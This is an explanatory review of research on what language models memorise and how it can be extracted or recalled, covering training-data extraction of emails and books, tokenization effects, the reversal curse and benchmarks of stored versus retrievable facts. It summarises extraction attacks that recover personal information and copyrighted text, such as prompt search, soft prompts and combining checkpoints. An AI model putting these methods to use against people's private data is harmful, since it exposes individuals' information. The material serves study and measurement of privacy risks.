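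Given enough attempts, a model might produce some emails by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this on emails that were not in Pythia's training data. Even with 500,000 samples per email, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

Luck is a bigger problem with short pieces of ordinary text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on Wikipedia text from before and after its training. It completed 10-token passages from the newer text about 24% as often as those from the older text, so roughly a quarter of its apparent successes on the older text were not evidence of memory. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as widely accepted as long enough.

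The last 24 hexadecimal characters of a digest are a short string, but a model that had never seen the digest would get them right only about once in 2⁹⁶ attempts. One correct completion in a million samples would therefore be overwhelming evidence of memory, as long as the prompt did not contain the answer. At that rate, though, the memory would be of little use to someone with only a few attempts.

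### Whole books

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used probabilistic extraction on 17 open-weight models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking 100 tokens at each step and calculating the probability that the model would continue the first 50 with the next 50. The table gives the share of two books that three of the models could produce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta over the Llama models.

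| Model | Book | 50% or more | 10% or more | 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
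| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even the 1% column is a demanding test, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 tokens only 0.5% of the time. Most of the 50 books the researchers studied in detail looked more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*. Quotations and copies of *Harry Potter* probably appear in many other places on the web.

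With 100 tokens of prompt instead of 50, the probability of the next passage of *Harry Potter* often rose well above 90% for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then tried to get the entire book from its 60-token first line. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, using beam search with eight alternatives, and each batch was added to the prompt for the next. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the oldest text dropped out, so the prompt soon consisted entirely of the model's own output. The researchers intervened only to add the next chapter's heading at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop. After nine attempts with different settings, they had a nearly identical copy of the book.

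A short prompt was enough here because the model soon generated a long, accurate prefix to continue from. Similarly, if a model starts a digest from `password:` and gets the first few characters right, those characters should cue the rest. Most failures should therefore occur in the first few characters, and sampling many times could find the occasional completion that starts correctly.

### Prompts that work better than the true prefix

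The true prefix may not be the best prompt. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) puts a "soft prompt" before it, a series of numbers fed directly into the model instead of words. An attacker who has some of the training passages can adjust these numbers to make the model complete those passages correctly, then use the same numbers with other prefixes.

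In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues used ordinary instructions instead. GPT-4 first turned a training passage into a request for that passage. A second model then rewrote the request 24 times, and the researchers kept the version with the best score and repeated the process twice more. The score rose when the tested model's answer overlapped with the passage and fell when the request did, because a model can copy text from a request without having memorised it.

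The final instructions produced 23.7% more overlap with the training text, in relative terms, than the true prefix did. On code, for example, the Alpaca model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.32 out of 1. The method also gives credit for partly correct answers, which makes sense for prose but is less useful for digests, because a digest with half its characters right is still wrong.

Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, asked how many different prompts lead to the same string, reasoning that a firmly memorised string should be reachable in many ways. Their search started with an arbitrary prompt and replaced tokens, using the model's internal calculations to choose promising replacements, until the model wrote the target exactly. They counted a string as memorised if repeated searches found enough sufficiently different prompts. The required number of prompts depended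 on the string's length and how well the model could already complete it, and averaged 2.62 in a sample of web passages.

The researchers tried this on 95 famous quotations. With Pythia-6.9B, 90% of searches succeeded for quotations that counted as memorised, and 10% for the others. This comparison is partly circular, because whether the searches succeeded was part of how quotations were counted as memorised. Two further tests are more convincing. When the researchers changed one or two words in each quotation, the share that counted as memorised fell from 84% to 3%, and for 94 of the 95 altered quotations the search found a prompt that produced the original instead. They also tried 1,000 random sequences of 5 to 15 tokens, and the search never found a prompt for any of them.

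Most of the prompts that worked had little to do with the meaning of the quotations, but their format mattered. When the researchers wrapped the prompts in the usual chat markers, the share of quotations that counted as memorised by the chat version of Llama 2 fell from 89.5% to 20%.

A successful search is weaker evidence if the target is an ordinary sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran a similar search on Llama 2 13B and found a short prompt that made it produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model was trained. A digest is more like the random sequences, so finding several different prompts that produce the same digest would be better evidence, as long as the prompts did not encode it.

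### Using several models

Different versions of a model do not memorise exactly the same strings. More and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 10% of what smaller models had memorised was missing from larger ones. In their own tests, they recovered more than 1.5 times as many passages by combining versions of Pythia saved at different points in training as from any single version. When they varied two things at once, such as prompt length and model size, they recovered two to three times as many as in their standard test of one model with one 50-token prompt.

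The researchers also looked for 2,000 items of personal information. The best single model produced 22% of them, models of five sizes together produced 31%, and several saved versions together produced 33%. The researchers already knew the right answers, but someone who didn't would have to pick them out from many wrong ones. That could take a lot of work for a telephone number but is trivial for a preimage.

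### Where to cut the digest

Eight characters of a digest are not always a better cue than seven, although we have treated them that way so far. This is because models process text as tokens, and a prompt can end in the middle of one.

Suppose a model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the digest of "password" into groups of three characters: 5f4, dcc, 3b5, aa7 and so on. (Real tokenizers are less regular.) In the training data, 3b5 was a single token. If the prompt stops after 5f4dcc3b, the model receives 5f4, dcc and 3b. The correct next character is 5, but in the training data this digest never contained the token 3b followed by a token beginning with 5. The prompt is even misleading, because the tokenizer would have used the token 3b5 if the next character were 5, so a final 3b suggests that the next character is something else.

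*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in English. A small Llama model received "natural language processin" and gave the letter g a probability of only 0.2%. In its training data, "processing" was always one token, so the separate piece "in" was evidence that the word was not "processing".

Xu and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when a prompt ends inside a token. They asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code. The prompt contained the whole text and then the beginning of the repetition, so the models only had to copy the rest. When the beginning stopped inside a token, accuracy fell by 60 to 96 percentage points. On code, Llama 3.1 8B got 99% right when the prompt ended between tokens and 5% when it ended inside one. Larger models did no better. The researchers suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer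 usually splits text, and so give the correct continuation a lower probability. The tests covered Chinese, German and code, but hexadecimal strings should have the same problem whenever several characters form one token.

Token healing can often fix this. It splits the prompt into tokens, removes the last one, and has the model generate a replacement that begins with the removed characters. In the digest example, it would remove 3b and allow only tokens that start with 3b, so the model could generate 3b5 and continue with the same tokens it saw in training.

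Removing only the last token is sometimes not enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of "Hello, worl" in GPT-2, where the last token is just the letter l. Token healing removes the l, but the most probable replacement is l again, and the model goes on to write "worlwide". ByteSampler, a more thorough method, considers every way of dividing the text into tokens that is consistent with the prompt, including those in which the last token extends past the end of the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-32B. Token healing raised accuracy to between 83% and 99%, depending on the type of text, and ByteSampler raised it to 100%.

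Both methods require control over how the model chooses its tokens. A tester without that control can try several prompts that end at different points in the digest. A model that fails after `password:5f4dcc3b` might succeed after `password:5f4dcc`, even though the second prompt contains less of the answer.

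## Why does recall depend on wording and order?

Asking a model for a fact can work much worse than giving it the text that preceded that fact in its training data. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022), Huang, Shao and Chang tested both methods on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the emails of Enron employees, which are part of GPT-Neo's training data. When given the 200 tokens that preceded an address, the largest model they tested produced the right address 8.80% of the time. When given "the email address of [name] is", it got one of the 3,238 addresses right.

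The best prompt that relied on the name recovered 1.24% of the addresses. It imitated the header of a forwarded email, with the line "--Original Message--" followed by "From:", the name and "[mailto:". The name and "[mailto:" alone recovered none, so the extra words helped even though they are the same for everybody.

Most of the recovered addresses followed a standard pattern for turning a name into an address, so the model may have guessed some of them. Addresses that didn't follow such a pattern are more like digests because they are harder to guess from the name. Prompts containing the surrounding text recovered 42 of these, and prompts with the imitation header recovered 4.

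Much of this difference comes from training, which only makes each token more probable after the tokens before it. If a tokenizer splits the digest of "password" into groups of three characters, training on the line `password:5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99` makes `5f4` more probable after `password:`, `dcc` more probable after `password:5f4`, and so on. It doesn't make "password" more probable after the digest, because "password" comes before the digest in the line.

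The line also doesn't train the model to write the digest after `What is the MD5 digest of "password"?`. That question will work only if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one `password:` produced. A search engine can find the pair from either the password or the digest, but training a language model makes a continuation more likely after its original context, and other prompts may or may not produce it.

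### How a model looks up a fact

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately. The final state of the last token determines the prediction for the next token.

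Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They switched off parts of the computation and measured what happened to the answer. They found three steps:

1. The early MLPs add information about the subject to the state of its last token, here the end of "Beats Music".
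2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring words in the subject's state were related to the subject. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The third step also matters, because the right answer typically ranked only about thousandth in the subject's state before an attention head extracted it.

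This process can work in one direction and fail in the other. When a prompt mentions Beats Music, the model adds related facts to its state for "Beats Music", including the connection to Apple. A prompt about Apple starts from a different state, which may not include Beats Music.

The three steps are better established than their location in the network. Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, and only the first token of each answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-style models, but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention. Geva and colleagues also mention earlier work in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where the fact seemed to be.

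### How a model recites a passage

Recalling a long string takes more than one lookup. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Yang and Potts made two copies of a Pythia model and continued training both on nearly the same data, adding a set of new passages for only one copy. This let them compare a model that had memorised a passage with one that had never seen it.

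Many later tokens were unaffected when the researchers disrupted the model's internal state for the prefix. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening one instead. The prefix therefore did not trigger the whole passage at once. The copy that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. The researchers concluded that a model rebuilds a passage token by token, using memory for some tokens and general knowledge of language for the rest.

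With a digest, nearly every character has to come from memory. When Huang, Yang and Potts shuffled the tokens of their passages, the models usually memorised less of them. Speicher and colleagues found that more random strings were easier to learn, but they compared random strings only with each other, so the two results are compatible. In text without a clear structure, the memorised tokens also depended on more of the rare tokens in the prefix. The exact characters in the prompt should therefore matter more for a digest than for a sentence.

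Researchers still disagree about whether particular parts of a model hold memorised text. Earlier studies pointed to MLPs or attention heads, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorisation. Huang, Yang and Potts doubt that the text is stored in any one place. They tested methods meant to make a model forget a passage. With two of the methods, the original prompts still recovered 22% of the passages in full. Starting or stopping the prompt at a different point, or replacing a word with a similar one, raised this to 56%, so the methods had blocked recall from some prompts but not others.

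### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Perhaps a model that has memorised a text only needs to learn how to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. One began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

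They trained a small model with GPT-2's design on all the biographies. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included the other half's biographies but no questions about them.

When the training text had one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy if given the preceding text. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions. A larger model trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies failed in the same way, whereas varying the training text did help.

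| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording in the same order | 41% |
| Five with different wording in different orders | 96.6% |

The researchers then used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe applied right after the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, hardly better than chance. Its accuracy reached nearly 100% just before the employer's name appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned that a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied Communications at MIT works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at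 Meta. A question that mentions only Anya leaves out most of those details. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify all six facts right after the name.

In Geva and colleagues' terms, the model trained on single biographies failed at the first step because the name did not bring up the facts. It did answer 33% of questions about dates of birth, which fits this explanation because the date of birth always came immediately after the name.

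The biographies are artificial, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses a version of them, cites evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. Real training data is less uniform, which makes complete failure less likely. Allen-Zhu and Li found that giving some people varied biographies improved the model's answers about people who had only one. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography.

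### The last few words of the prompt

The biographies don't show whether a model must learn each fact in several forms or can learn a form of request from other facts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this by training models in two stages. In the first stage, one model learned invented capital cities only from statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another learned the same capitals from five forms, including questions and lines like "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both models learned new capitals from identical statements.

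Both models then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. After "- Capital of X:", a form new to both, the first model was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Training the first model four times as long on the new facts made no difference. A third model, trained on lines with the wrong capitals, still got 63.9% right, which means that much of what it had learned was the form rather than the facts.

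The end of the prompt mattered most. Across sixteen forms of request, the model trained only on statements was right 2% of the time when only the prompt's last word matched the training sentence, 42% when the last two words matched, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage at the start did not change which forms worked, which is similar to what Satvaty and colleagues found for long prefixes.

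Jang and colleagues also copied the model's internal state just before the answer from a form of prompt that worked into one that failed. Accuracy on the failing form rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The model had learned the facts, but the failing prompt had not put it in the right state to retrieve them.

These were small models trained on very few forms of request. A modern assistant has been trained on many, so it should do better on the digest question, but it may still have trouble with a request for part of a memorised string. In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li describe models that could give a person's full date of birth but not the year alone, because the year had always followed the month and day. A model might likewise fail to give the last eight characters of a digest that it can write out in full.

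### The reversal curse

Changing the order of a fact can impair recall more than changing its wording. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that mentions B and asks for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by training GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 versions of each fact, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible.

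When the description came first in training, GPT-3 named the person 96.7% of the time from the description, but gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the description 50.0% of the time and named the person 0.0% of the time. (Descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names.)

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have partly memorised the right one, as with the planted number in *The Secret Sharer*, but Berglund and colleagues found no sign of this in GPT-3. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set, so taking more samples would not have helped.

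In a test on 1,000 real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Asked about those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But the original Llama models, which had no such training, also did much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

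Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem in models trained from scratch on their biographies. Even when given all six facts about a person, the models almost never produced the person's first name unless the training biographies had put some of the facts before the name. They also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*, where it gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8%.

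### Causes and remedies

Berglund and colleagues suggested that recall depends on order because each training update is based only on the current prediction. When a model learns to predict B after A, the update may add information about B to its representation of A. Adding information about A to its representation of B would be useful later, but it would not improve the current prediction.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether the model has to practise predicting A. They trained Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. When a blank covered the name (A), the model had to predict it after reading the description. This raised accuracy on Berglund and colleagues' reversed questions from near zero to 45.0%. When the blanks never covered the name, accuracy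 was 0%.

The training does not seem to have given the model a single record of each fact that works in both directions. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a probe could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the reverse as a second entry, although their probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

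*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that reversal failures come mainly from the order of the names, rather than from models not understanding that two relations are inverses. After training on "A is the father of B" for invented families, models could learn to answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy. That question uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question put B first.

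Several remedies change the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. They argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", without reversing any facts. A model with a billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to about 50%. They also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer that learns only forward facts gives every candidate for the reverse answer the same score, which matches what Berglund and colleagues saw in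 GPT-3. With the extra sentences, the right candidate scores highest. This counts against Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that models trained from left to right cannot search backwards at all.

Another approach is to let the model use text on both sides of a gap. Diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, showed no reversal failures in Zhu and colleagues' tests. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which reading in both directions did not eliminate these failures. Some left-to-right models learn to fill gaps by training on documents with a middle section moved to the end. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that these models recalled a memorised passage better when more of the context came from before the gap.

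The reversal curse is much weaker in recent large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones.

### Does the plaintext or the digest come first?

Web pages print hash pairs in both orders. A tutorial usually gives the password and then its digest, because that is the order of the calculation. Hashcat, a password-cracking program, saves its results as the digest, a colon and the password, which is also the order of Yudkowsky's imagined list. A question runs backwards when it asks for the item printed first, so asking for the preimage runs backwards for the tutorial's pairs but asks for a continuation of Hashcat's.

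The evidence above suggests the following results for a model that has seen a pair many times, always in the same order, and must answer immediately.

| Prompt | Plaintext first in training | Digest first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage question | Fails, unless the model guesses | Works if the wording is familiar |
| Digest question | Works if the wording is familiar | Fails |
| Short prefix, `password:` | May work, but the cue is ambiguous | Fails |
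| Long prefix, `password:5f4dcc3b` | Works | Probably works |

When the plaintext comes before the digest in the training text, asking for the preimage reverses the order, as asking for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son does. Since "password" is easy to guess, the digest of a less obvious word, such as "Anthony", would be a better test. If Berglund and colleagues' result carries over to hashes, the right word will be no more probable than other words of its kind, and drawing a thousand samples will work little better than guessing that many times. The model might do better if it can reason before answering, since it could recall the digests of likely words and compare them with the one in the question.

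The digest question follows the order of the training text, but it could still fail for the same reason as the questions about Anya. If the pair appears only in copies of one list, the model may have learned to produce the digest from "password" together with the preceding lines, which the question omits. This problem is less likely for pairs that also appear in tutorials, where the surrounding text varies.

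When a list puts each digest before its password, a question asking for the preimage includes an excellent cue, because the full digest identifies the pair and the answer is one common word. The question's wording could still make recall harder. The list has a colon between the digest and the password, so the best prompt is probably `5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99:` with nothing after it. The short prefix `password:` should fail to retrieve the digest, because "password" ends its line in such a list and the next line starts with the digest of a different word.

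The digest of "password" is so common that a large model's training data almost certainly contains it in both orders, so the model could answer both questions. Digests of rarer passwords are more likely to appear in only one order, and a model could easily answer one question about them but not the other.

The long prefix can work whichever order the model saw, because the first eight characters of the digest may be enough for the model to produce the rest, even if it has never connected them with "password". A correct completion therefore shows that the model has memorised the digest, but not necessarily the pair. A tester could check this by replacing "password" with another word, as in `letmein:5f4dcc3b`. If the model completes the digest just as often, "password" was not helping.

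## How often can a model complete a fact but not answer a question about it?

Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could complete invented biographies but not answer questions about them. To find out how common this is with real facts and large models, researchers have to test a model on the same fact in several ways.

### One prompt gives a lower bound

Early studies used fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models such as BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". They wrote only one sentence for each kind of fact, and another wording might have worked better, so they argued that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows.

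In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to raise that bound. They collected other wordings from Wikipedia and made more by translating sentences into German and back. Small changes in wording affected the model's answers. BERT's first choice to complete "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but it correctly chose Microsoft to fill a blank before "released the DirectX". Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a sentence about players' positions raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Across 41 kinds of fact, a small version of BERT got 31.1% right with the original sentences and 39.6% with a weighted combination of wordings. For 52.6% of the facts, at least one wording produced the right answer.

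Some of these successes were probably guesses. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%, and a wording can raise the score just by making common answers more likely. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that, when the task was to name where somebody worked, the wording "was born in" got 40% right and "used to work in" only 11%. Cao, Lin and colleagues then built a second set of facts in which every answer was equally common, and the accuracy of a larger BERT fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The model kept giving the same few answers, and its five most frequent answers for each kind of fact made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8% of the facts.

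A model can also guess some answers from the names in a prompt. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score fell from 32.5% on the original test to 23.3% on a version without the easily guessed facts. Trying more prompts therefore recovers more memorised facts but also produces more lucky guesses.

### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google and the Technion, tested storage and recall separately. The "empty shelves" in its title are facts that a model never stored, and the "lost keys" are facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. The researchers built a benchmark, WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

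Every fact links two things, such as a band and one of its members. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money mentions that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form it. The table shows how the benchmark tests this fact.

| Task | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article, up to the words "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, with a question in place of the unfinished sentence | Bobby Paterson |
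| Direct question (two wordings) | A question asking which bassist helped to form the band | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | A question asking which band Paterson helped to form | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice (four versions) | Each direct or reverse question, with four possible answers | Bobby Paterson or Love and Money |

The researchers tested 13 models, sampled eight answers to each question, and used another model to grade the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of the first two tasks, and as known if it passed all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers included the question in context because a chat model might continue the article sensibly without mentioning Paterson. They turned thinking off for both encoding tasks because a model that can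 reason might work out a fact it had not stored.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

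Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which were among the best models when the study appeared in February 2026, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. However, 26 to 34% of all the facts were encoded but not directly recalled. With thinking, this share fell to 11 to 12%. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the completion tasks missed very few of the facts that the models could answer questions about.

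Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, which is close to the real results. Results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the true effect of the scoring must be smaller, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

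By a simpler measure that leaves out the reverse questions, GPT-5 could not reliably answer ordinary questions about roughly one in six of the facts it could produce in context.

The researchers also concluded that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that were encoded but not recalled, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%. But a model that encodes few facts can fail to recall only those few. Among encoded facts, direct recall improved with size, from about 6% in the smallest Gemma model to about 47% in the largest.

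### Rare facts, reversed questions and different wordings

The researchers used page views to compare rare facts with popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Recall differed much more. Without thinking, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Other leading models showed the same pattern, but small models often had not encoded the rare facts.

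The scoring probably exaggerates this difference too. If the chance of passing each task fell from 95% to 89%, the share of encoded facts would hardly change, but the share passing four independent questions would fall from 81% to 63%. Still, the result suggests that a wrong answer about an obscure fact is not proof that the model never learned it.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. Of the facts they did not know, the larger models failed 40 to 50% only on the reverse questions and another 15 to 30% in both directions. With multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

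The researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned the link in both directions and merely struggled to recall it in reverse. However, a model can also answer a multiple-choice question using the forward direction. If the options include Love and Money, the model can recall that Paterson was the band's bassist and match him to the question, without having learned a link from Paterson to the band.

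Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of the researchers' 104 comparisons, which covered every model with and without thinking. One version of each question stayed close to the article's wording, and the other was more conversational. Jang and colleagues found a very large effect, but in a small model trained on a single form of request, while modern chat models have seen questions in every ordinary form. The comparisons also used overall success rates, which can be the same for two wordings even if the model fails on different facts. Both wordings were also much more like a normal question than the start of a password list is.

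Models trained to think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, compared with 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a 2-point gap between the two.

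The Gemma models had no such training, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This made all but the smallest more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but it also made the models less consistent.

### The first token of the answer

The first token of an answer can be enough for a model to recall the rest, even without the dozens of words of context that an article provides. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked models a question, started the reply with the first token of the correct answer, and let greedy decoding write the rest.

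The study tested 16 open models on three sets of English trivia and search questions. The main results leave out questions with one-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors corrected by the cue | Correct answers made wrong by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
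| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 85% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between 20 and 50% of the errors in every model, and between 40 and 50% in all but the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them.

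Models were most uncertain when choosing the first token of an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that uncertainty alone predicted whether the answer was right nearly as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer. Supplying the first token also corrected more of that model's errors than all the longer prefixes combined. This fits the earlier suggestion that most failures to recite a digest occur in its first few characters.

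Averaged over the 16 models, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice without the cue, and still corrected 30.3% when more than a thousand other tokens had been more probable.

Accuracy rose only when the reply started with the correct token. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points. In the two Llama 3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy. The researchers tried a neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", on the 8B model, and it made almost no difference.

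They also tested the cue in seven languages. It helped in all of them, but least in Arabic and Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and so reveals less of the answer. This suggests that some of the cue's benefit comes from the information it contains.

### Is the model just guessing from the cue?

Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and its reply has to start with P. It might output Paris without having memorised anything about those games. Sok and colleagues designed a control called crossed cues to test for this kind of guessing.

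They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a place or a person, and started replies to each question with the first token of each correct answer. If the answers were Paris and London, each question would get one reply starting with P and another starting with L. Every token was therefore correct for one question and wrong for the other. The pairing matters because some tokens are easy to continue whatever the question is. After "Leon", for instance, a model may write "Leonardo" with high confidence.

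The control used only questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer. These made up 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, and the cue had corrected 40% of them. The main comparison also included only cases in which the model had assigned the correct and incorrect tokens probabilities within a factor of 2.7 of each other.

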